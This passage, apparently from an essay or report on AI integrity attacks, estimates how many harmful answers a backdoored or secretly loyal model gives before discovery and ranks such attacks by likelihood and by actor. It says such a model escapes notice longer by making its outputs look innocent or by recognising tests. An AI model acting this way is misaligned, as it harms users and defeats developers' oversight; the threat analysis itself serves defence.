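If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the tampering produces an average of 10,000 harmful answers before anyone discovers it, however often it acts. A backdoor that activates 60,000 times a week would reach that number in about 28 hours, and one that activates 600 times a week would take about 17 weeks. Making each answer look more innocent lowers *p*, so the tampering produces more harmful answers before it is discovered. Subtle security flaws are therefore more worrying than gibberish, which the first user to see it would probably report.

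The delay matters more for reversibility. It makes tampering harder to reverse mainly when people or other models keep building on the results. In 17 weeks, the imaginary company would release at least two more models, and might use the tampered one to write or grade their training data. Customers would also build more software with the tampered model. A hidden inefficiency in a training run could last just as long without becoming much harder to repair, because nothing learns from it.

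A loyalty that activated more reliably than Lamerton and Roger's would do more harm, but auditors and users would have more chances to notice it, unless the model could recognize tests or make its actions look innocent.

Developers also have to consider how likely each kind is. Banerjee and Aarne rank sabotage among the easier attacks and sophisticated loyalties among the harder ones, which is almost the reverse of a ranking by possible harm. They consider insiders moderately likely to attempt an integrity attack and nation-states the most likely, though a state may do it by recruiting an insider. A company that prepared only for the worst case could remain vulnerable to attacks that a single angry employee could carry out today.
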